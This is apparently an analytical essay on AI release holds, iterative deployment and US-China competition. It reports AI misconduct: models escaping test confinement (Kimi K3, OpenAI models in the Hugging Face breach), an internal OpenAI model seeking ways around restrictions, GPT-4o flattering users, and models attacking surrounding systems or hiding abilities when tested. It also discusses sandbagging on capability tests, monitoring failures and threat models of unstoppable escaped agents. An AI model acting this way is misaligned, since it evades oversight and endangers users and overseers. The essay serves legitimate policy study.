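The correction also reverses the paper's conclusion about social welfare. In Qi's main illustration, where the first firm gets 70 percent of the market, a delay half as long as *t*∗ lowers welfare from −0.587 to −1.144. With quality unchanged, welfare would instead rise slightly, to −0.576. This is weak support for delays, since the gain comes only from postponing a release that does more harm than good.

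Qi's conclusion could still hold if something outside the game fixed the release date. For example, if a large customer were going to choose a supplier at time 0.72, a firm facing a delay of 0.3 would have to freeze its design by 0.42. A rival abroad that didn't have to wait could create similar pressure.

A delay that applies to every developer does not remove other reasons to rush. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race between two firms in which a disaster would hurt both equally. If the firms are equally safe, the harm from a disaster does not affect the choice between leading and following, much as the delay does not affect it in Qi's game. But if each firm believes it is safer than its rival, each has an extra reason to go first, and that reason is stronger when the potential disaster is larger.

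### Harm, repair and preparation

Qi assumes that harm falls as quality rises, and that a perfectly developed model causes none. This combines capability and safety in one number. Mythos Preview showed that frontier models have become better at hacking as they have become better at writing software. If a developer would have spent the extra time making its model more capable, freezing the design early might make the model less dangerous.

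Qi also assumes that nobody learns or repairs anything during the wait. In the example, harm equals (1 − *q*)², so a fall in quality *q* from 0.51 to 0.34 would raise harm by 82 percent. Reviewers would have to remove 45 percent of the harm to offset that. They might do so for some dangers, as the new filter for Fable 5 suggests. Qi accepts that a delay could be worthwhile if it screened out bad models.

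Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study a similar race in which firms that wait can test their models. Suppose there is a 55 percent chance that both firms' models are unsafe, which testing would reveal. A safe model earns a total of 1 in each of two periods, an unsafe release costs a total of 1 in liability, and a firm that releases first gets 80 percent of the later market.

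| | Rival releases now | Rival tests first |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm releases now** | 0.175 | 0.260 |
| **Firm tests first** | 0.090 | 0.225 |

Each firm earns more by releasing now than by testing first, whatever its rival does, so both release now and earn 0.175. If a rule made both test first, each would earn 0.225. Developers in this position would have a reason to welcome a delay that applied to everyone and little reason to cooperate in evading it, though each would still gain by evading it alone.

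Qi's game also leaves out preparation by people outside the two firms. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a laboratory that can give defenders a new model before attackers get it, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing. Early release to defenders was the laboratory's best choice in 80 to 95 percent of the simulated cases, but these percentages are weak evidence because the inputs came partly from language models' judgments. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* cautions that attackers hurry if they expect defenders to repair the flaws.

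### Minimum standards and earliest dates

Qi recommends a minimum quality standard instead of a delay. In the example, if society counts harm at its full value, the best release date is 2.64, when quality reaches 0.93. A regulator could bring about release at that date by forbidding any release below 0.93. Firms would have no reason to stop early, since they couldn't sell a model below the standard, and no reason to wait once they had met it.

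Nearly all of the benefit comes from ending the race. In Qi's main illustration, welfare is 0.705 under the best standard and 0.702 if both firms agree to wait until time 2.40. Qi notes that a minimum standard is equivalent to a minimum development time, because quality in the game depends only on development time. A shared release date, as in *Rolling Thresholds*, could therefore work as well as a standard. The important difference is whether developers can move the date by choosing when to give notice.

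Outside the game, time doesn't guarantee quality, which is a good reason to prefer a standard if someone can define it. Qi points to the European Union's repeated delays in producing technical standards for its AI Act, and warns that a standard nobody can define precisely may act as a delay in practice. Regulators also have to measure safety through tests, and a developer can train a model to pass them without making it equally safe in situations the tests don't cover.

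### Submitting an early version

Any hold on a finished model has to specify what the developer may change during the wait. If the developer can change anything, it can submit a rough version early and replace it later, and reviewers will have tested a different model from the one customers get. The White House reduces this risk in its August framework by asking for nearly finished models. A ban on all changes, however, may force the developer to release a model with a flaw it already knows how to fix.

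*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that under the EU's AI Act, a provider that makes a "substantial modification" to a certified high-risk system must complete a new assessment and wait for a new certificate. Changes that the provider planned for in the original assessment generally don't count as substantial. A law on frontier models could similarly let developers list expected repairs in advance, but it would need an exception for urgent, unforeseen fixes. Otherwise, a developer that found a serious flaw on day 25 of a 30-day wait would have to choose between hiding it and restarting the wait.

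There is little evidence on whether developers would submit early. The American holds of 2026 provide almost none, because they came with so little warning that developers had little chance to rush submissions ahead of them. O'Brien reported that OpenAI complied when the administration asked it to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol, but said that such a process should not become "the long-term default". China's filing rule would be a better test. Qi predicts that models released under such rules will be measurably worse, but doesn't measure them. A fair comparison would be difficult because American export controls also limit Chinese developers' access to the best chips.

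### Relabelling a successor

A developer can avoid the wait if its new model doesn't legally count as new. Version numbers are the easiest measure to manipulate, but developers can also get around more technical ones. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) compares ways of deciding when a modified model needs fresh regulation. It rates a threshold based on the cost of the changes as easy to measure but somewhat open to gaming. A threshold based on computing power is also easy to measure, but it misses changes that increase risk while using little computing power. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) suggests that companies could adapt a model with prompts instead of further training, then argue that they hadn't substantially modified it, even if the effect was the same.

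A developer could also divide one large improvement into several small ones. If a rule applied only to single rounds of extra training above 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the figure in California's SB 1047, a developer could run three rounds of 2.9 × 10²⁵ and add almost three times the limit without triggering a delay. Regulators could prevent this by adding up all changes since the last version that went through a waiting period.

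Neither paper reports a developer doing any of this to avoid a waiting period. But the chip industry shows how quickly a company can design a product around a threshold. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of powerful AI chips that could exchange data at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Within weeks Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its restricted A100 chip with that speed cut to 400. The government rewrote the rule a year later.

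A capability test is harder to avoid by relabeling a model, but a company might train its model to underperform on the test. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on the tested tasks, which should bring out hidden abilities. They could also have AI systems search the company's research records for signs of such training. Both checks require much more access than a regulator would get from a finished model and a form.

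### Storing up data and computing power

A hold on training does not stop the construction of data centres. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses the AI Futures Project's example of an 18-month period between automated coding and AI that beats top experts, and assumes that a laboratory's computing power doubles every six months. If the laboratory halves the share of its computing power that it spends on capability research, the period lengthens only to 22.1 months, because it has more computing power by the time it reaches each later stage.

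Under the same equations, a laboratory that completely halted capability research for three months would restart with 41 percent more computing power than it had when it stopped. A halt at the start of the 18 months would delay the end by only about 1.1 months, and one starting in month 12 would delay it by about 2.2 months. These figures depend on Gan's illustrative assumptions, but Lifland likewise expected Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining to have little effect.

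Developers could use a mandatory delay to prepare for the restart. The AI Futures Project warns that companies might generate and stockpile training data during a pause, and that their staff would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. A developer could also use a short delay to design its next training run more carefully, which might improve safety as well as speed.

A pause may lower total risk even if developers progress faster afterward. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), an early pause lowers total risk, while one that starts after month 12.8 raises it. The result for early pauses assumes that danger rises only in proportion to the speed of development. If it rises faster than that, the faster progress after a pause could add risk.

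A long hold becomes more fragile as it continues, because a developer that broke it could gain ground faster. Computing power that doubles every six months grows by about 12 percent in 30 days, which is unlikely to produce a dramatic jump, but it grows sixteenfold over two years. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) estimates that the time a trailing developer would need to catch up with the leader falls from 12 months to 5.74 after both have paused for 24 months.

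*Rolling Thresholds* proposes raising the limit on the size of training runs in steps to prevent a sudden jump, so that a limit still applies after each wait. A developer then couldn't put all its stored computing power into one enormous run, but it could still start many runs at the permitted size or use the extra power to improve a model after its main training.

### Using the held model internally

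Internal use has the best evidence of these responses because developers already do it. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports, based on more than two dozen sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than those they sell. An Anthropic mathematician used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. People at both companies were debating whether to stop releasing new frontier models to the public and keep them for internal use.

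Those companies held the models back because of safety concerns, and no law required them to wait. Still, a developer can evidently benefit greatly from a model it doesn't sell. In earlier interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 people who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only 20 percent expected a public release.

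Delaying release costs a developer some sales but may not slow its research at all. It could even speed up research if the company gives its own staff the computing power that would have served customers. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A release delay does nothing to stop a model from escaping or sabotaging work inside the company.

Executive Order 14409, as published in the Federal Register, leaves developers the option of using a new model internally. A law that did cover internal use might still leave gaps. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) warns that current rules blur the line between research, which they exempt, and deployment, which they regulate. A company could classify its daily use of a new model as research and avoid the obligations entirely.

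A mandatory delay before release could also weaken voluntary restraint by giving firms more time to hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that could both limit themselves to the pace at which safety work advances. Each holds back because it expects that if it raced, the other would too. But if neither can see the other's internal models until release, a firm can race in secret and keep the lead it builds. Suppose that safety work advances at half the speed of unrestricted development. A firm that races for 60 days before its rival notices gains a lead equal to 30 days of full-speed progress. When the risk of disaster is moderate, the firms keep holding back only if the period of secrecy is short enough. A 60-day hold on release would lengthen that period by up to 60 days, which could be enough to make them race.

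Fudenberg and Koh's model probably overstates the temptation to cheat, because it assumes that a hidden AI model can't cause a disaster before its release. Their suggestion to let an outside evaluator such as METR track internal models is still sensible, because rivals wouldn't have to wait for a release to learn that someone has sped up. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies report what their internal models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who oversees them. If developers had to file such a report on the first day of a hold, a regulator would at least know whether the model was idle or already being used to develop its successor.

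## Holding a model back versus learning from its use

When only a developer's own staff use a new model, few people can find its faults. OpenAI bases its main argument for early release on this. Under its approach, which it calls iterative deployment, it releases a series of increasingly capable models and corrects each one using what it learns from that model's use. If the argument is right, a mandatory hold could make AI more dangerous by delaying the discovery of faults.

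### OpenAI's case for releasing early

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), OpenAI argued for deploying weaker systems first, so that people would not have only "one shot to get it right" with a powerful one. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that is generally smarter than people.) OpenAI said most expert predictions had been wrong so far, so it expected to learn more by releasing models and adjusting quickly than by planning in the abstract. Scott Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, restated this as the claim that people prepare better when change is gradual and they have "concrete AIs to think about".

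In March 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argued that if AGI arrives in a series of steps, developers can learn from each system how to make the next one safe, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". On this view, developers could practise for a sudden leap to AGI only by treating weak systems with exaggerated caution.

The argument assumes that real use reveals failures that tests miss, and that many small steps are safer than a few large ones. It also assumes that people can survive the early failures and correct them. If these assumptions hold, delaying a model would do harm by reducing the time for learning.

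In 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of its GPT-2 model for fear of misuse, and released the model in stages over nine months. In 2025 it attributed that caution to the sudden-leap view. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, objected that the GPT-2 release was already iterative, since OpenAI had shared lessons at each stage. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company* (2025), Brundage also thought the 2025 statement leaned towards releasing models unless someone had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. An approval review instead puts the burden of proof on the developer.

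OpenAI doesn't oppose every delay. In 2023 it suggested that developers might at some point need an independent review before training future systems. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expected periods when OpenAI would have to solve serious problems before going further. In September, he told Axios (2026) that progress on alignment and safety would probably set the company's pace "from here on". The disagreement is mostly about whether a law should delay every new model, including those with no known faults.

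### What users found

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered them, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company released the update because the usual tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it first seemed to like it. None of the tests required for a launch measured flattery. By Sunday, April 27, early use had made the problem clear. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

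This is close to an ideal case for iterative deployment. The public found in three days what the tests had missed, OpenAI could reverse the change, and it added tests for flattery to its launch process. But some of its expert testers had said before release that the model "felt" slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway because the trial users liked it. More time before release might not have helped, but a reviewer with less at stake in the launch might have listened to those testers.

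Users could also see the flattery, whereas misuse is harder to spot from outside. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that two months earlier it had caught a group, which it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state, using Claude to attack about 30 organisations, a few of them successfully. Anthropic learned how the attackers were using its product and closed their accounts, but it couldn't undo the thefts. A way around Fable 5's safeguards, discovered within days of the model's launch, did less harm because Amazon's researchers reported it and Anthropic could train a better filter.

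The first premise is therefore well supported. The claim that people can correct early failures is only partly true, because in these cases they could fix the model but not all of the harm.

### When nobody can take the model back

The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment 22 days later, on July 8, and found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks. By then, anyone could have downloaded the weights. CAISI added that people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can bypass even strong safeguards. A 30-day hold would have given CAISI time to finish before the release, if it had received the model on the first day of the hold.

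Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had something like a trial period. From July 16, Moonshot offered the model on its own servers, where the company could still change or withdraw it. On July 23, the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI reported in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that the model's safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting offensive hacking. Moonshot published the weights four days later (Willison, 2026). The reviewers had found the fault before the weights were published, but nothing required Moonshot to wait until it was fixed.

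Copies of Kimi K3 were already widespread when another fault came to light. On August 7, *Chinese AI model breaks through constraints* (Chivers, 2026) reported that the model had broken out of the confines of a cybersecurity test. It did not try to hack anything after getting out, but the test answers were freely available online, so hacking may have been unnecessary.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot responded to the risk of misuse by removing material on cyberattacks from the training data for K3's successor before releasing its weights. But this couldn't change the copies of K3 that people had already downloaded.

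| Fault | First public access | When testers or users found it | Could the developer correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o's flattery** | April 24, 2025 | Within 3 days | Yes, by restoring the old version |
| **GLM-5.2's weak safeguards** | June 16, 2026, with weights | Within 22 days | Not in existing copies |
| **Kimi K3's weak safeguards** | July 16, 2026, on Moonshot's servers | Within 7 days | Yes, until it published the weights on July 27 |
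| **Kimi K3's escape from a test** | July 16, 2026, on Moonshot's servers | Reported after 22 days | Not in existing copies |

The models' limited ability probably reduced the damage from these two releases. On average, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. The same sequence with a stronger model would be much worse. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that developers should consider how a malicious user could modify a model before sharing its weights.

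### Are small steps safer?

Suppose the risk of a serious failure grows with the square of the jump in capability, because a large jump brings several unfamiliar abilities at once. If one big jump carries a 9 percent risk, three jumps, each a third as large, carry a 1 percent risk apiece, or about 3 percent in total. On this assumption, OpenAI is right to prefer small steps.

But each release may also carry some risk regardless of its size, because attackers get a new product to probe and staff have to adapt the safeguards. If that adds one percentage point per release, the total risk is 10 percent for the single jump, about 6 percent for the three jumps and about 10 percent again for nine smaller jumps. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how dividing progress into smaller steps helps only up to a point.

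Developers also have to learn something between one model and the next. In early 2026, the median time between releases was 49 days. At that pace, a leading laboratory would have released another model before METR finished either of its autumn reviews of Anthropic's July models. Even when a developer finds a fault quickly, it may not know how to fix it. Anthropic, for example, described the narrow pursuit of tasks in one generation of models after another.

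*Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* makes almost the same assumption about small steps as OpenAI. It expects alignment research to need models near the frontier, and tests designed for one generation to work on the next. The paper and OpenAI differ on how long the gap between generations should be.

Both approaches would be undermined if behaviour changed abruptly while capability grew smoothly. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, called OpenAI's 2025 statement strong given its assumptions, but strongly disagreed with several of them. The statement's assumption of continuity looks weak. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models stopped when they met a restriction and went back to the user, but this one often kept looking for a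 way around it, which OpenAI's existing tests had not shown.

OpenAI discovered this during limited, monitored use by its own staff. It suspended access, built tests from the failures, improved the training and began monitoring whole sessions instead of only single actions. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access. The episode supports iterative deployment, as OpenAI says, but the public was not involved, so a hold before release would have allowed all of this learning.

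### Harm before any release

OpenAI published that account on July 20, 2026. The next day, OpenAI (2026) disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, in which two of its own models had escaped from an internal test. One was a research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release. OpenAI named the prototype as the main cause in its technical report, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

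A hold before release could not have prevented what the prototype did, because there was no release to delay. Iterative deployment wouldn't have caught the problem either, because it relies on users, and they would never have received the model. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* had argued in January 2025 that testing before public release does nothing about a model that misbehaves during training or internal use. A rule that applies earlier could have made a difference, such as one requiring a developer to prove that its test environment is secure before putting a capable model in it.

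OpenAI had already had chances to learn. In late May, one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI has since conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that at least a week passed between the first misbehaviour and when OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI.

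Misbehaviour during testing at Anthropic went unnoticed for longer than the three days it took to notice GPT-4o's flattery. The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed on July 30 dated from April (Willison, 2026). This suggests that public use exposes faults faster than internal testing does, though millions of people could have noticed the flattery and almost nobody was watching the tests.

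Anthropic says that OpenAI's disclosure of its own incidents prompted it to search its records, where it found the incidents described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. It urges other laboratories to search their records too. A few days before Anthropic's report, Helen Toner called on OpenAI to share far more detail "so we can learn from it" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). If developers have to report their failures, they can therefore learn from one another without releasing a model. A law that imposed a hold could also require such reports.

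OpenAI's partial defence is that it ran the test without the safeguards used in its public products, to measure the models' full ability. It says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that those safeguards would probably have prevented the incident. If so, GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, was safer in public use than in the laboratory, and a rule that assumes danger begins at public release would overlook the greater risk during testing.

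### Which holds cost learning

Suppose Alder, the imaginary company from the earlier examples, finishes a model on day 0 and would normally start training its successor on day 60. How much Alder can learn from public use of the first model before that training starts depends on which step the law delays.

| Rule | Public release | Successor's training starts | Public use before training |
|---|---|---|---|
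| **No hold** | Day 0 | Day 60 | 60 days |
| **60-day hold before release** | Day 60 | Day 60 | None |
| **90-day hold before training** | Day 0 | Day 150 | 150 days |
| **Both holds** | Day 60 | Day 150 | 90 days |
| **Staged release** | Small group on day 0, everyone on day 60 | Day 60 | 60 days, by the small group only |

OpenAI's objection is strongest against a hold on release while training continues. Alder would then start training its next model without any evidence from public use of the last one, but it could still use later discoveries when shaping the successor's behaviour or building its filters. A hold before training more than doubles the time for learning from public use. Even with both holds, Alder would get 30 more days of public use than with no law, though customers would wait longer for both models.

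OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 shows how a developer can use such a delay. While OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development, it used the hardest tasks from the test behind the July incident to check whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56 percent of these tests, while Astra never did. The result is only moderately reassuring, because a model that recognised it was being tested could also have avoided attacking. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28.

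Holding a model back conflicts with learning from its use when faults appear only in wide public use and the developer can still correct them afterwards. The conflict mostly disappears for faults that testers or staff can find before release. Holding back an open-weight model gives up much less, because what people learn after its release can improve only the next model.

### What a small group can find

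Staged release is a compromise that lets some people use the model while the rest wait, but it can miss rare faults. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one task out of a million. If 1,000 testers each give it ten tasks a day for 60 days, they complete 600,000 tasks and have about a 45 percent chance of seeing the fault at least once. If 100 million people use the model at the same rate, the fault occurs about 1,000 times on the first day.

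Public release is far better at finding rare faults, but only because it exposes many more people to them. This exposure does little harm when the fault is a rude answer, even if it takes 1,000 cases to find it. But even one attack on a hospital would be unacceptable, so the developer has a strong reason to pay for millions of simulated tasks before release.

The choice of testers matters as much as their number. Approved companies are unlikely to try the crimes that safeguards exist to prevent, and they don't ask a chatbot for personal advice. GPT-4o's trial users came from the general public, but the trial still failed because OpenAI measured whether they liked the answers.

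The staged releases of 2026 provide little public evidence that the method works. OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 with a small group for 13 days while it talked to the government. Altman said afterwards that the company had made "many changes" during those talks. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) pointed out that he did not say what they were, so outsiders cannot tell whether use by the first customers led to any of them. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations in September, but Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying customers would get it "in the coming days". A few days is enough to find a fault as obvious as GPT-4o's, but hardly enough to find and repair a subtle one. OpenAI also gave Astra's most powerful hacking features to a small group of testers first, and those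 limits were more useful because it set no date for lifting them.

A law could make the early stage more useful by setting a minimum length and requiring the developer to report its findings before widening access. It would also need to give someone the power to stop the next stage. Otherwise, a developer could do what Moonshot did and go ahead four days after reviewers found the fault.

### A first failure that nobody can undo

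Iterative deployment depends on the developer still being able to fix things after a failure. OpenAI accepts that this may not always be possible. In 2025 it listed the "irrecoverable loss of human thriving" among the possible results of AI failures, and in *AI progress and recommendations* it wrote that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to robustly align and control them.

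Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described one such failure in a memo that Axios quoted in September 2026. Ball foresees AI agents that nobody could switch off, because no single place would hold their weights. If a dangerous agent escaped this way, its developer might learn a lot about what went wrong but be unable to correct any of it. The failure could also come before release. METR points out that a company can take a model off the market or stop using it, but thieves can steal the model once it exists.

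Experience with weaker models is poor evidence about whether a stronger one would escape permanently, because a weak model can't do so even if it tries. If models misbehave only when they could succeed, every generation too weak to succeed will look safe. A hold can miss the problem too, since reviewers build their tests from failures they know about or can imagine, and an extra 90 days may not help them think of the ones they have missed.

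Both approaches therefore rely on near misses, failures that resemble the irreversible one but people survive. The state legislators who called for a pacing agreement in September described the behaviour of OpenAI's agents as a "warning shot", according to Senator Scott Wiener's office. But a near miss only helps if somebody acts on it. OpenAI missed several signs before July, though it slowed down considerably afterwards. If, for example, four in five irreversible failures would follow a visible near miss, and developers responded well enough to half of those near misses, they would prevent 40 percent of the failures. A law that forced them to stop after every near miss and fix the cause before resuming could raise that to 80 percent at most.

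The remaining 20 percent would come without a near miss, so neither users nor reviewers would have seen anything go wrong. For such cases, METR advises developers to forecast what a model will be able to do and not to build it if the available safeguards couldn't handle it. A developer or regulator that followed this advice would have to stop a training run because of a forecast, while every existing model still appeared safe.

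## Unilateral waiting, relocation and the race with other countries

Stopping a training run because of a forecast is hard to defend if a competitor elsewhere continues a similar run. Critics of holds raise this worry in three forms, often without distinguishing them: developers might move their training or launches to places without a hold, foreign rivals might catch up, and a company that waits alone might lose to companies that don't. The first two are forms of leakage, in which development or a competitive lead moves to places where the hold doesn't apply. The third is an argument for a mandate, since a law would make a company's domestic rivals wait too.

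### Moving the launch or the training

The relocation objection assumes that a rule applies only to what happens inside the country that adopts it, that developers can do the same thing elsewhere, and that moving costs them less than waiting.

The usual reply is that a large market can impose its rules on foreign firms, as the United States does with drugs. A Swiss or Indian company can't sell a new drug there without the FDA's approval, and the agency inspects factories abroad. Companies accept this because Americans account for more than 40 percent of the world's spending on medicines.

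But the FDA has never been able to stop a company from launching abroad first. In 1973 the pharmacologist William Wardell found that many new drugs had reached British patients before American ones, some by several years. Until 1986, American law generally barred companies from exporting drugs the FDA hadn't approved, which gave them a reason to build factories overseas. A hold that stopped American developers from serving foreign customers could similarly give them a reason to build data centres overseas.

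AI companies have treated the European Union similarly. Google released its Bard chatbot in the US and UK in March 2023 but in the EU only in July, after the Irish data protection regulator complained that Google had given it too little information. Meta's AI assistant reached the EU in March 2025, about 18 months after its American launch and nine months after the same regulator objected to Meta's plan to train on Europeans' posts. Apple kept Apple Intelligence features off iPhones in the EU for about five months and blamed EU competition law.

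In each case the company obeyed European rules for European customers and sold to everyone else in the meantime. Qi expects firms to do the same under the EU's AI Act, releasing earlier wherever its standards don't apply. So a large market can make foreign firms delay sales there, but not elsewhere. A regional delay is enough if the aim is to give local schools time to adapt. It does little against hacking, because a criminal elsewhere can use the model to attack a European hospital, and even less against an open-weight model published abroad.

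A hold on training has to be enforced differently. A law could forbid the sale of any model trained in breach of the hold, wherever the training took place. The FDA similarly keeps out drugs from foreign factories that fail its standards. But the regulator would have to establish when and how a foreign company trained its model, and the ban wouldn't deter a company that didn't sell to Americans.

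Moving training abroad is harder than moving a launch, and it is a serious problem for a long hold on training but not for a short one. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent in China, which leaves about 18 percent for all other countries. A developer facing a 30-day hold couldn't find a spare frontier-scale data centre abroad in time, but over a few years it could build one. The amount of new computing capacity added each quarter doubles every nine months, and if the total grows at that rate, about half the chips in use nine months from now haven't been installed yet. A government could respond to relocation with export controls on chips and model weights.

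### How large the lead is

The catching-up objection has four premises: that foreign developers won't wait, that they can keep improving without American help, that the waiting period is long enough to erase the American lead, and that losing the lead would be worse than the danger the waiting period reduces.

Chinese developers sometimes delay releases too. In August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). It let selected security companies try the model first. Two weeks is short, but some American companies wanted the government's access window to be the same length.

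Published estimates of the lead range from about three months to a year. The AI Futures Project compares the raw capability of American and Chinese companies, as does *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The other estimates compare models that anyone can download with closed ones. They come from the research group Epoch AI, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) and the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

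| Source | What it estimates | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| **AI Futures Project, August 2026** | American lead over China in raw capability | 4 to 8 months |
| **AI Futures Project, August 2026** | Time China would need to catch up if the United States halted | About a year |
| **Scher and colleagues** | Time China would need to catch up if the United States paused alone | About 6 months |
| **Raschka, December 3, 2026** | Best open-weight model, general ability | 93 days |
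| **Epoch AI, since January 2026** | Best open-weight models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| **Barry, October 2026** | Best open-weight model, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| **AISI, July 2026** | Leading open-weight models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Not all open-weight models are Chinese. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on an index where China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind.

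Raschka also counts from the day a closed model with the same score went on sale, and notes that laboratories may have reached that score earlier in private. That delay probably matters a great deal. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a commentary on Z.ai's model, estimates that Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months and very likely have far better models in-house. A three-month gap between products could therefore mean a gap of four to eight months between the best models the companies have.

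The gap also depends on the skill. On Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, GLM-5.3 scored 160, between OpenAI's March (157) and April (162) models, while the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that some of these scores come from only a few tests. AISI found that Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four months earlier on short hacking tasks. But in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

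Public tests can make followers look closer than they are, since developers can train for those tests. *How far behind are open models?*, which drew on 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. The gap also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the gap grew by a day for each day that passed without a better open model.

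The estimates of raw capability are the most relevant to a decision about a national hold. They are also the least well supported, because nobody outside the companies can test their unreleased models. The open-weight figures are based on better data, but they mainly show how soon criminals will get an ability that is now behind safeguards.

### Would a hold slow China as well?

The AI Futures Project's one-year estimate assumes that a halt would also slow Chinese companies, because they learn from American models and algorithms. If China needed a year to close a gap of four to eight months, it would be progressing at one-third to two-thirds of its present speed. Scher and colleagues' six-month estimate allows for little or no such slowdown.

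The main channel is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the practice had spread from universities to industry. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. An American official called industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

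The documents prove that distillation is common, but the projects described mostly improved smaller models, so they don't show how much it contributes to progress at the frontier. Interconnects argues that it isn't the main cause there. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as its predecessor and attributed the improvement to much more training afterwards, on more varied tasks and with more computing power. A company can't copy the practice tasks or the systems for running them by collecting another model's answers, but it may be able to buy them. Interconnects adds that American data companies were selling such tasks to Chinese laboratories, which a hold on American models wouldn't stop.

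In the autumn of 2026, American companies tightened their defences against distillation, and for more than two months no Chinese company released a major new flagship model. Then Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. The commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* ("After two quiet months, did Kimi K3.1 Pro save face?"; 佘, 2026) calls this a direct counterexample to the idea that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation. The release does refute that extreme claim, but it is weak evidence against a partial slowdown. The quiet months fit a partial slowdown rather well, and Moonshot could have used outputs that it or others had collected earlier.

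How much a hold slowed China would also depend on its form. A hold before release would keep Chinese developers from querying the new model until the hold ended, and if the hold came before training, there would be no new model to query. But under the nine-month rule on research use, American companies could sell a new model immediately. Chinese developers could then train on its outputs, and perhaps use it in their own research, months before its American makers were allowed to use it in theirs.

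Theft could matter more than any of these factors. The AI Futures Project says American companies' security couldn't withstand a determined foreign government, so China might steal whatever they develop by racing ahead. Slowing down while improving security could even give the United States a larger lead later. This depends on companies using the time to improve security, as Anthropic said it would when it reassigned staff during its six-week delay.

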